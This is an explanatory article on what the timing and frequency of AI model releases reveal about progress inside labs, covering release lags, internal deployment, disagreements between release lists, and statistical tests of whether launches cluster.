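# What the timing and size of AI model releases reveal about progress inside the labs

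## How a model goes from training to release

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek build general-purpose AI models, the programs behind assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. Such a company (a lab, or developer) trains a model in private, lets its staff try it, and may later release it to the public. Outsiders see little besides the launches, and a lab may already have a better model that it has not released. Several labs sometimes launch models within days of one another. Whether that reflects a development in the research depends on how a model gets from training to release and how long that takes.

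### 14 March 2023

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4, Anthropic launched Claude, and Google announced a set of AI products for developers and office workers. Readers that day could easily have concluded that the three labs had reached the same point at once.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model to report its tests and risks, dates the end of training to August 2022. "Training" there must mean pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, because the card goes on to describe a good deal of further training. Buck reads it the same way in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, and puts the interval between pretraining and release at about seven months. The public had also encountered GPT-4 before the launch. GeekWire reported that Microsoft confirmed on the afternoon of the launch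 that its Bing chatbot had been running an early GPT-4 for the past five weeks, as many people had assumed.

Claude was older still. Six days before the launch, Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than deploy it. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that the company finished Claude in summer 2022, about three months before ChatGPT appeared. Both dates could be right if work continued from spring into summer. If not, the company's own statement, written within a year of the event, is probably more reliable.

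Chief executive Dario Amodei told Perrigo that Anthropic held Claude back to avoid triggering a race, and he gave the same reason on a podcast in February 2026, NDTV reported. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its past decisions as cautious, but the 2023 statement, made before this story became part of its reputation, is consistent with his account. In it, Anthropic wrote that it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude* (2023), partners including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had already been using Claude for months in a closed trial. The post gives no training date, and the model customers got may well have had much more training than the 2022 one.

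Google's announcement, *The next generation of AI for developers and Google Workspace* (Kurian, 2023), offered selected developers a private preview of an interface to PaLM, Google's language model, and promised writing features in Gmail and Docs to a limited set of testers. It released no new model to the general public. VentureBeat reported that Google had briefed the press the day before, and that GPT-4 was rumoured to launch at a Microsoft event on the 16th, so its launch on the 14th came as a surprise. If Google was trying to get ahead of a competitor, it was therefore more likely Microsoft than OpenAI.

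The date the three companies shared is therefore almost no evidence of when the research happened. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* called the timing unfortunate for Anthropic, since GPT-4 took most of the attention.

A model's release lag is the time between its being ready inside the lab and its public release. A lag figure is of little use without a stated starting date, because "ready" can mean different things. Counted from the end of pretraining, GPT-4's lag is about seven months to the launch, or about six to the Bing preview. But OpenAI ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, so that version existed in its tested form only days before the public got it. Figures can also change meaning when other sources repeat them. OpenAI wrote that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launching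 GPT-4, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says the model was available internally for six months, which is a slightly different claim.

### The stages, and what shows from outside

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders see almost nothing of pretraining while it happens. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes an extreme in which only a select group inside the developer knows that a system exists, even after training is complete. The lab decides when to stop training, largely based on a computing budget it set in advance.

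Post-training turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant. For GPT-4, people wrote example answers and ranked the system's attempts. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs, and less from model size alone. A lab can therefore launch several products from one pretraining run, so a new product name doesn't prove there was a new run.

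An AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to pretrain large models that they never release, and to use those models' outputs to train the cheaper ones that they sell. This technique is called distillation.

Post-training has no obvious end point. Developers save snapshots of the model along the way, compare them, and decide when one is good enough. OpenAI described two versions of GPT-4, an early one with minimal safety training and the one it released. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested early versions for the ability to copy themselves and gather resources. It did not have access to the released version, which could handle longer texts and was somewhat better at solving problems.

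Internal use can begin while post-training is still under way. An internal model is a trained model that a lab's staff can use but the public cannot, while a public model is one that outside customers can use or download. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment in much the same way, by who has access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition in favor of one based on what the model does, because a model already on sale can still do sensitive work inside the lab. It calls models that the public cannot use "unreleased". This is a fair point for a regulator worried about accidents, but working out how far ahead a lab is still depends on knowing which models the public lacks.

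Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records that the company gave staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems. This was the first time Anthropic had held such a review before internal use. The company published the card on 7 April, so outsiders had no official account of the model for six weeks. For most models, labs never disclose when internal use began.

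That blind spot matters because staff use these models to build the next ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as upstream of public release, meaning that what a lab runs in-house today affects what it can launch later, and when. Researchers disagree about how long labs will keep their best models internal. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and a fifth expected public deployment. Keeping these models internal gives a lab an advantage in research, but leaks, a habit of boasting and the need for revenue make release more likely.

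Safety testing overlaps with all of this. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, the month GPT-4 finished training. Anthropic gave several outside groups, including government organisations, access to Mythos Preview for testing. Everyone else generally learns the results from the system card at launch. The developer usually decides whether the results are good enough, often using a safety policy it wrote itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. The report describes risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few governments starting to make parts of it a legal requirement.

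A published policy is a poor guide to release dates, though. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said its policy had not required the decision.

Limited access comes next. The developer picks the partners and can usually withdraw access. Solaiman places release methods on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available to other software through an interface, and downloadable in between. Outsiders may learn of the model from a partner, or may use it without knowing what it is, as Bing's users did.

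Developers' plans for this stage sometimes fail. Stability AI intended to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before releasing the weights (the model's learned parameters), but someone leaked the weights after 12 days. For some models, limited access is the last stage. In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and does not have the relevant safeguards.

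Public release is the only stage with a date that everyone can check, but a "public" model may not be available to everyone. OpenAI's own site at first offered GPT-4 only to developers and to subscribers paying $20 a month (Morris, 2023, *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*). Company leaders set the release date and can move it for reasons unrelated to the model. They cannot take back an open-weight model after release, because anyone can download its parameters.

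### Scores and gaps

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or software bugs to fix, that testers use to score and compare models. An index combines many benchmarks into one number. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, and Anthropic computes its own version. Good scores tend to overstate how useful a model is in real work, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap.

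The capability gap is how much better the best internal model is than the best public one, on a stated scale. If a lab's best internal model scores 160 on some index and the best public model scores 154, the capability gap is six points. If public models have been gaining a point a month, the public is about six months behind. The release lag could still be only about two weeks, if the lab finished the internal model last week and launches it next week.

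Release lag and lead over public models can also move in opposite directions. In the second half of 2022, Claude's release lag grew each month that Anthropic kept the model unreleased, while its lead shrank because OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

### Why launches bunch together

A release cluster is a set of launches by several labs within a short, stated window, say seven days. There are three usual explanations.

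A shared breakthrough can lead several labs to build models with the same new method, which may reach them through a paper, a departing employee or a rival's product. Publication dates are a bad guide to when labs learn of a method. Buck notes that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data, before Google's DeepMind published them. Labs also misjudge what their rivals know. Buck has heard that OpenAI kept quiet about its early reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, but wrongly assumed that its competitors already knew the technique.

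Releases may also cluster because labs make incremental progress on similar schedules. Each lab ships an upgrade every few months, so with enough labs, some launches will land in the same week by coincidence.

The last factor is competitive pressure, where a lab with a model more or less ready times its release to match, pre-empt or overshadow a rival's.

| Explanation | Order of launches | Size of the step | Similarity of methods | Last-minute changes of date |
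|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared breakthrough | One lab first, others once they have rebuilt the method, often months later | Large, above each lab's usual rate | High: the same new method in each model | Few |
| Incremental progress on similar schedules | No stable pattern | Modest, in line with earlier upgrades | Only what the whole field already uses | Few, mostly for technical reasons |
| Competitive pressure | Hours or days apart, just before or just after a rival | Any size; sometimes a preview or waiting list in place of a full launch | No particular prediction | Common: launches brought forward, surprise announcements |

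These explanations can all be true at once. A breakthrough can give several labs something to launch in the same season, their ordinary schedules can narrow the timing to a month, and a rival's press invitation can determine the day. March 2023 had some of each. OpenAI and Anthropic both used reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ranking method described above. Anthropic's months of partner trials look like an ordinary product schedule, and nothing in its account suggests that it rushed to match GPT-4's release. Google's announcement, two days before Microsoft's event, looks the most like competitive timing. VentureBeat mentioned a Bloomberg report from the previous week that Google had ordered generative AI to be added to all its biggest products within months.

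Competition can also delay a release, which the table leaves out. Amodei kept Claude in-house for fear of starting a race. OpenAI gave a similar worry as one reason for its six months of safety work on GPT-4. Forecasters it hired predicted that waiting another six months would reduce racing, but OpenAI launched without the extra delay. Buck thinks that rivalry now mostly pushes labs to release soon after they finish training and testing, but that this would reverse if one lab got far enough ahead to stop worrying about the others. Outsiders would then learn the least from the releases of the most advanced lab.

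## Choosing which releases to count and which dates to use

An outsider needs a dated list of releases to work out which of these explanations fits a run of launches. Several lists exist, but they differ widely. For 2025, one has 7 entries and another has 84. The compilers chose different labs, used different rules to separate new models from updates, and sometimes meant different things by a release date.

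### Four dates for one model

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, recommends recording four milestones for each model: when it is announced, when customers can first use it on a provider's servers (hosted access), when its weights are published, and when a particular user can put it to work. Commey studies whether withholding a powerful model delays attackers more than defenders, which depends on what each group can do and when.

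The Chinese lab Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access on 16 July 2026, then published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips), so many people who can download it can't run it. The wait for weights varies widely. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2, while Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came with weights the day they were announced. Commey picked these five cases to show the range, so we can't infer a typical wait from them.

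Dating a model by its announcement instead of the release of its weights can put it in a different release cluster. By the dates in Epoch AI's list, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Kimi K3 was announced on 16 July, a week after GPT-5.6, but its weights came out eleven days later, on 27 July, three days after Opus 5.

For closed models, the long wait is usually between announcement and access. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. Epoch AI records both dates but uses the release date to calculate how long each model led its index. By that measure, o3's predecessor, o1, led for 98 days, until a Google model overtook it. Counting o3 from its announcement would cut o1's lead to three days. The April date is right for a leaderboard because the score belongs to the version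 released then. The December date is better for tracking progress inside OpenAI, since a company that announces a model already has some form of it. Access still matters for rivals that want to train on the model's outputs, because they have to wait until it is hosted.

A company can open access to a hosted model in stages. When Meta announced Muse Spark in April 2026, anyone with a Facebook or Instagram login could try it that day, but the API was in private preview for selected users (Willison, 2026).

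Lists also differ because compilers follow different conventions or make mistakes. To study how share prices move around launches, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, compiled a calendar by hand from company documents. They date xAI's Grok 3 to 17 February 2025, while Epoch AI has 9 April. They give DeepSeek-R1 two dates, its release on 20 January 2025 and the US market's reaction on 27 January, but count it once, on the earlier date. Epoch AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro under 31 March 2025, but its figure of 98 days for o1 is consistent only with a Gemini release on 25 March, the date Borri and colleagues use. The vendor DemandSphere (2026) corrected six release dates in an April audit of its model tracker, which then covered about 40 models. Errors of a few days hardly affect a yearly average, but they can make a seven-day cluster appear or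 disappear.

### Which models and which labs

Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) counts 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven labs between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. It excludes image and video models and counts several models launched together by one lab as one. *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), by the automated research service Keenable, counts 223 releases from ten labs since 2018. Keenable took these from a website called the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker and warns that its extraction may contain errors.

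| Source | What it counts | Releases in 2025 | Average days between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models that beat every earlier score on its index | 7 | 52 |
| Borri and colleagues | Major launches by five labs | 16 | 23 |
| Segreto | Flagship models from seven labs | 24 | 14 |
| Keenable | Public language models from ten labs | 84 | 4.3 |

The spacing in the top two rows is 365 days divided by the count. The investment firm ARK reported that the median for five US labs fell from 37.5 days in 2023 to 11 in early 2026. Segreto's median for the first half of 2026 is 7 days and covers seven labs, two of them Chinese. The investor Tunguz (2026) reported the highest rate, about 20 models a month from major labs, or two every three days.

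The number of releases depends heavily on whether variants are counted separately. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, which Epoch AI lists as three entries but Segreto would count as one. Epoch AI merges different settings of a model only if they share a name and a release date, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro remain separate.

Counting only "flagship" releases also leaves room for judgment. Segreto found that the average gap between Anthropic's releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026 up to July. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Epoch AI lists six Anthropic launches from 5 February to 30 June 2026, with an average gap of exactly 29 days, so these are presumably the six that Segreto counted. Two of them are Sonnet models, Anthropic's mid-size line, and leaving them out raises the average gap to 41 days.

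SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) applies a stricter rule, leaving out point releases and minor updates. It counts six releases from Anthropic and five from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. The rule is hard to apply consistently, because the releases counted include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which look like point releases. *Visual reference for frontier large language models* classifies a model as new based mainly on how its developer markets it. This rule is easy to apply, but a lab can raise its own count by choosing bolder names.

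These choices can reverse a conclusion about a single lab. SwiftAlerts shows Google catching up in 2026 after a flat 2025, while Segreto found that Google's gaps widened in 2026. Both wrote in mid-2026 that Meta had shipped no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, although Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026. SwiftAlerts counts DeepSeek V4, whose Pro version scores about three points lower than Muse Spark on Epoch AI's index, so a performance threshold can't explain the omission. SwiftAlerts' figure of zero Meta releases in the past year therefore looks like a mistake.

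Lists of public models also omit models that labs keep to themselves or share only with partners. Epoch AI's data includes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but without a date or a score.

### How new labs shorten the gap

If two labs each release a model every 60 days and their launches are evenly spaced, outsiders see a launch every 30 days. If two more labs join at the same pace and the launches remain evenly spaced, outsiders see one every 15 days. The industry's gap between launches has halved even though no lab has sped up, which is called the composition effect. The industry's average gap in days is one divided by the total number of launches per day across all labs.

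Segreto's average gap between releases across the whole industry was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto attributes these figures largely to the composition effect, but that effect seems to explain less of the fall since 2024 than Segreto suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic together launched a model roughly every 55 days in 2024 and every 16 days in 2026, which is about 3.4 times as often, compared with 3.6 times for the industry. The number of labs mostly explains why the industry's gap is 8 days when even Anthropic's is 29.

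It also makes extrapolation risky. Segreto's trend line reaches one launch a day in about 2029 or 2030 for the whole industry, but not until about 2031 for Anthropic alone and 2033 for OpenAI alone. These dates rest on three or four yearly averages.

### New launches and new records

Counting only models that set a new record avoids most of the argument about which variants to count, because minor updates rarely set one. But this method requires choosing an index, and different indexes rank models differently.

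Keenable reports the average gap between benchmark leaders over the latest five records, using an index called temperature2. The average was 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 at the end of 2025 and 28 by July 2026. The average of the last five gaps between leaders on Epoch AI's list varies much less, at 58, 48 and 41 days on the same dates. Five gaps averaging 147 days add up to about two years, so Keenable's first figure probably still includes GPT-4's time at the top, which lasted 352 days on Epoch AI's index. The 16-day figure covers only about eleven weeks in late 2025, when several labs launched models close together.

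Users may also disagree with an index about which model leads. Willison counted four changes of "best" model in November 2025, ending with Claude Opus 4.5, which he thought most practitioners would rank first for the next couple of months. Epoch AI's index had one new leader that month, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Opus 4.5 never led it.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the median model now stays on top for about seven weeks. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which found 17 leaders between February 2024 and June 2026. Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. Its list of record-setters shows Claude Fable 5 passing GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in June 2026, but its page on how long models lead shows GPT-5.5 Pro still 0.3 points ahead. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores when it adds models and benchmarks,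 which was enough to reverse their order.

On Epoch AI's list, eight of the 17 changes of lead were OpenAI replacing its own model, so The Decoder's statement that the lead had changed hands 17 times makes it sound as though rivals overtook one another more often than they did. The typical model leads for seven weeks, but OpenAI held the lead for about seven months, from 16 April to 18 November 2025, and then for about six months, from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026.

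### Whether faster launches mean AI is speeding up AI research

In June 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick argued that if AI can improve itself even in a limited way, labs should be shipping products and models more and more often. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other lab. SwiftAlerts tested the claim on five labs' releases since early 2023 and found the pattern he described. Anthropic's releases per year had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while DeepSeek's were steady.

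SwiftAlerts describes a plausible mechanism for faster progress. Anthropic's engineers use its coding tool, Claude Code, to write the software that trains and tests the next Claude, and OpenAI uses its own tool, Codex, in the same way. This would let the companies work faster, although the models themselves don't learn between versions.

But the same pattern could come from more money, better management or a decision to release more often, as SwiftAlerts acknowledges. Segreto adds that labs stopped saving their improvements for an annual flagship and began shipping point releases. That switch shortens the gaps between releases even if research goes no faster, though a lab can make it only once. Several launches can also come from one pretraining run, and competition gives every lab a reason to release whatever it has.

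The timing also counts against self-improvement as the main cause. Willison says coding agents (programs that write and test software largely by themselves) became good in November 2025. Most of the fall in Anthropic's average gap from 116 days to 55, and in OpenAI's from 103 to 52, had already happened by then. The further fall in 2026 fits Mollick's argument better than the earlier fall does, but it fits the other explanations equally well.

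Segreto proposes a more demanding test, in which the gaps between releases should shrink while the improvement per release holds steady. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. The top score rose by 12.4 points between December 2024 and December 2025, then by 7.4 points in the six months to June 2026, a yearly rate of about 15. Segreto's count of launches rose from 24 in 2025 to a yearly rate of about 43 in 2026. Launches therefore became nearly 80% more frequent, while the top score rose about 20% faster, a speedup small enough to be noise. The gain per launch fell from about half a point to about a third of a point. Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 as linear, at 14 points a year.

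Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the top score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and labs began to rely more on reinforcement learning. The acceleration came well before coding agents were good enough to be a likely cause.

But the evidence for a straight line stops in mid-2026. A chart of the index by Globaia shows Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, far above the 162 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June. Part of the difference comes from a change in the scale, since GPT-4 is at 122 on this chart and 126 on the older list. Globaia leaves open whether the November jump is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb. A steeper climb that lasted would support Mollick's argument much better than a count of launches does, but it wouldn't identify the cause. Measurements from inside a lab, such as Anthropic's of its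 own acceleration, are more direct evidence about the cause.

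## Testing whether launches fall together more often than chance

The more often labs launch models, the more often their launches coincide by chance. To interpret two launches in one week, we first need to know how many such weeks to expect if labs ignored one another. No published study appears to have tested AI launches this way, so the figures below are rough illustrations calculated from published launch dates.

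### Two labs that ignore each other

The simplest assumption is that each lab's launches follow a Poisson process, meaning they happen at random at a steady average rate, regardless of when that lab or any other lab last launched. If a lab's launches are m days apart on average, the chance of no launch in a stretch of w days is exp(−w/m), and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−w/m).

Segreto's average gaps between launches in 2026 are 29 days for Anthropic and 35 for OpenAI, or 12.6 and 10.4 launches a year. OpenAI has about a 1 in 35 chance of launching on any given day, so the two labs should share a launch day by chance 12.6 ÷ 35 = 0.36 times a year. However, labs nearly always launch on weekdays. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) lists 47 launches by eight labs between November 2022 and August 2025, and all but two fell between Monday and Friday. Counting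 only the year's 252 or so working days raises the figure to 0.52, or roughly once every two years.

In Björkegren's list, two labs launched on the same day once, on 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and the first Claude came out. A list of that length would have about one such day by chance.

Launches within a week of each other are far more common. A week either side of an Anthropic launch is a window of 15 days, because the day itself counts. The chance that OpenAI launches in that window is 1 − exp(−15/35), or 35%. The chance that Anthropic launches within a week of a given OpenAI launch is 40%. Even if neither lab paid attention to the other, more than a third of launches would fall within a week of one by the other lab, so a headline about one lab answering the other within days may be describing a coincidence.

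*Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) examines whether floods set off epidemics. It gives formulas for how many coincidences to expect by chance between two unrelated series of events, and how much that number varies. If the two labs' launches were unrelated, the formulas give an average of about 4.4 Anthropic launches a year with an OpenAI launch within a week, and a standard deviation of 1.7. Eight of the 13 Anthropic launches would have to fall that close to an OpenAI launch for the result to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

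Even that is only a guide, because the formulas assume that the window is much shorter than the typical gap between events, and 15 days is not much shorter than 29. Where the assumption fails, Donges and colleagues recommend simulating random launches and counting the coincidences.

### Four labs in 25 days

Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a flagship model. If each lab launched at random and independently of the others, once every 52 days on average (OpenAI's rate in 2025), it would have a 38% chance of launching in a given 25-day span. The chance that all four would launch in that span is 0.38⁴, or about 2%.

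The 2% applies to a 25-day span picked in advance. A year contains hundreds of overlapping 25-day spans, and people would have noticed a cluster in any of them. Under these assumptions, about 1.5 launches a year would complete a set of all four labs within 25 days. If overlapping sets count as one episode, unconnected labs would produce a run like the one in late 2025 about once a year.

The result is sensitive to the launch rates. Equal rates are assumed for convenience, and they make complete sets more likely than unequal rates with the same total number of launches, because a slow lab is often the one missing. Slightly lowering the overall rate has a larger effect. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) lists 20 launches by the same four labs from 7 August 2025 to 27 May 2026, or one every 59 days per lab. At that rate, the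 result falls from 1.5 to about 1.0.

Their list also contains a tighter cluster. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November, and Google, xAI and Anthropic followed by 24 November, so all four labs launched within 12 days. With gaps of 52 days, chance would produce a cluster that tight only about once in four or five years. This is better evidence that something unusual happened, although anyone who tries several window lengths and reports the most striking one will always find a cluster that looks unusual.

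### Minutes apart

Anthropic and OpenAI launched models within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026. Their 12.6 and 10.4 launches a year make 131 possible pairs. A year has about 2,016 working hours, counting eight hours a day. If each lab is equally likely to launch at any time in those hours, the two launches in each pair have a 1 in 2,016 chance of falling within 30 minutes of each other. We would then expect about 0.07 such pairs a year, or one in roughly 15 years.

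If both labs prefer the same two hours of the morning, perhaps because reporters and customers on both American coasts are then at work, the figure rises to about 0.23 a year, or one every four or five years. Most people would also have been surprised by a coincidence between two other labs, so those pairs should be counted too. If all seven labs on Segreto's list kept the same working day, some pair would launch within half an hour of each other about 0.4 times a year. The true figure is lower because two of the seven are Chinese and work in a different time zone.

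One pair of launches minutes apart is much stronger evidence against chance than one pair days apart, because chance is much less likely to produce so small a gap. Finding such pairs requires launch times, but most release lists record only the date, and a list that mixes time zones can put launches minutes apart on different days.

### Regular schedules and shared calendars

Unlike labs in the random model, real labs space out their own launches and aim for many of the same dates.

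If a lab launched models at random times, 29 days apart on average, it would follow one launch in five with another within a week. Labs seldom do this, since a second launch would take attention from the first. Anthropic's six launches on the list by Thomas and colleagues are all at least 13 days apart. OpenAI's are less evenly spaced, with GPT-5.3 Chat and GPT-5.4 listed two days apart in March 2026.

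*Seismicity characteristics based on the spatiotemporal ETAS model in North China* describes a quick check for regularity that earthquake researchers use. The check divides the standard deviation of the gaps between events by their average. The ratio is near 1 for random events and near 0 for evenly spaced ones. It is about 0.95 for all 20 launches together and lower for each lab alone, from about 0.5 for Anthropic and Google to about 0.75 for OpenAI. Each lab has only three to five gaps, too few to be sure its launches are regular, because random launches would often give ratios this low in such small samples.

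The combined stream also looks random when measured by waiting time. Thomas and colleagues wanted researchers to commit to an experiment in advance and then run it on the next model released, so they calculated how long researchers would have to wait. From a random day in the period they studied, the average wait was 14.5 days and the median was 10.3. In a purely random stream, the median is 0.69 times the average, which here would be 10.0 days. But several regular schedules combined also look random, so this result is only weak evidence about whether the labs watch each other.

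When unconnected labs launch at regular intervals, the number of coincidences between them varies much more than if they launched at random, though the average is the same. Suppose two labs each launch exactly every 30 days. If their schedules start two days apart, all 12 of the year's launches will seem coordinated. If they start 12 days apart, none will. The average over all possible starting points is about six, as it would be for random launches, but any given year produces either 12 or none. In a test that assumes random launches, the 12 would look like overwhelming evidence of coordination, even though they all came from a single chance alignment of the two schedules.

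Shared dates are the bigger problem. Developer conferences happen at the same time each year, and few companies want to launch a product in the last week of December. After mid-December, the American and European labs on Björkegren's list launched nothing for 66 days in the winter of 2023–24 and 70 days in 2024–25. The four American labs on the list by Thomas and colleagues went 49 days without a launch in 2025–26, from 17 December to 4 February.

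One such gap is weak evidence, because a random stream of 20 launches averaging 15 days apart has a slightly better than even chance of containing a gap of 49 days or more. Long gaps also occur at other times of year. No lab on Björkegren's list launched anything between 25 September and 5 December 2024. A break in the same weeks three winters running is stronger evidence. A lull in January crowds launches into the rest of the year, so launches from different labs coincide more often even if the labs are only taking the same holidays.

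Lunar New Year seems to attract launches in China. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) describes a wave of releases around the 2026 holiday, when Chinese people spend a lot of time online. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 on 16 February, a day before the holiday, and ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 and Zhipu's GLM-5 came out in the same season. The paper calls the wave a Schelling point, a choice people converge on without discussion because each expects the others to make it.

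Baciak and colleagues don't test this statistically, and labs that each wanted the holiday audience would produce the same wave of releases even if they ignored their rivals. The paper also places Claude Opus 4.6 after the Chinese releases, although Anthropic launched it 11 days before Qwen 3.5.

Lunar New Year is useful for testing because its date changes each year. It fell on 10 February in 2024, 29 January in 2025 and 17 February in 2026. Alibaba released Qwen 1.5 six days before the holiday in 2024, DeepSeek released R1 nine days before it in 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 one day before it in 2026. The launches moved earlier and later with the holiday, as we would expect if labs timed them around it rather than on a fixed yearly cycle. But these are three hand-picked cases, and a proper test would include every Chinese launch over more years.

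### Shifting each lab's whole sequence

A better test keeps each lab's own rhythm and breaks only the link between labs. It works as follows:

1. Before looking at the dates, choose the labs, the period, the rule for which models count, and how close two launches must be to count as a pair, say seven days.
2. Count the pairs of launches by different labs that are that close.
3. For each lab, draw a random number of days and move all its launches later by that number. Launches that run off the end of the period re-enter at the start.
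4. Count the close pairs again, and repeat with new random numbers several thousand times.
5. Find the share of shifted versions with at least as many close pairs as the real dates. If it is very small, chance is a poor explanation.

Shifting all of a lab's launches by the same amount preserves the number of launches and nearly all the gaps between them, in the same order. Two labs with regular schedules will sometimes launch at similar times in the shifted versions too, so the test accounts for chance overlaps that the random model misses.

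The software package CoinCalc (Siegmund, Siegmund and Donner, 2016) offers something close to this. One of its three significance tests uses the random-launch formula, another scatters the events at random, and the third builds artificial series by drawing gaps at random from the real ones. The third test accounts for regular spacing but loses the order of the gaps, which shifting preserves.

For a first look, no simulation is needed, because the average count over all possible shifts follows from arithmetic. In the 294 days that Thomas and colleagues cover, two launches placed at random have a 5.04% chance of falling within seven days of each other. The list has 148 possible pairs of launches by different labs, so the average shifted version has 148 × 0.0504 = 7.5 close pairs. The real dates have eight. The same calculation for other window lengths, and for Björkegren's list, gives:

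| List | Maximum days apart | Close pairs in the real dates | Average after shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, 20 launches, 2025–26 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| | 14 | 16 | 14.2 |
| Björkegren, 47 launches, 2022–25 | 3 | 3 | 6.7 |
| | 7 | 11 | 14.4 |
| | 14 | 23 | 27.8 |

Neither list shows launches falling together more often than chance would predict. On the longer list they fall together slightly less often, but the difference is small enough that it could be luck. If the difference is real, one possible explanation is that labs avoid crowded weeks. *Racing to Release (2026)*, which studied models built by modifying someone else's open-weight model, found that these models receive less recognition when many appear in the same short period. They also receive less when their developers take longer to release them, so waiting for a quieter week could reduce recognition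 too.

Five of the eight close pairs on the 2025–26 list come from the 12 days in November 2025, and the remaining three from the other nine months. November may have been exceptional, but the test provides no evidence that labs generally launch together.

The result depends on which models are included, as it does for release counts. Thomas and colleagues exclude models specialised for coding, which removes OpenAI's launch on 5 February 2026, when it and Anthropic released models almost simultaneously. On their list, OpenAI and Anthropic never launch within a week of each other, whereas shifting the dates produces an average of 1.8 such pairs. Their dates come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and can differ by a day from the labs' own. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are eight days apart on the list, so a one-day difference is enough to make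 them a pair.

### What the test assumes

Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, proved that a version of this test rarely finds a connection that does not exist, provided that at least one of the two series is stationary, meaning that its general behaviour does not drift over time. On simulated pairs of unrelated series in which neighbouring values tended to be alike, a standard test usually found a false connection, while the shift test did so in 10 cases out of 1,000. When the series were connected, the shift test detected this in 869 cases out of 1,000.

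Labs have been releasing models faster, so launch rates are not stationary. Random shifting spreads launches evenly through the period, while the real ones crowd towards the end, where they are more likely to be close together. The test can therefore report clustering when labs have only sped up. New labs can also produce false clustering, since shifting can give DeepSeek a launch in early 2023, before the company existed. Both problems tend to produce too many close pairs in the real dates, so the shortfall of close pairs in Björkegren's data is more convincing evidence against clustering. Limiting the test to a year or less, with labs active throughout, reduces both problems but leaves fewer launches to count.

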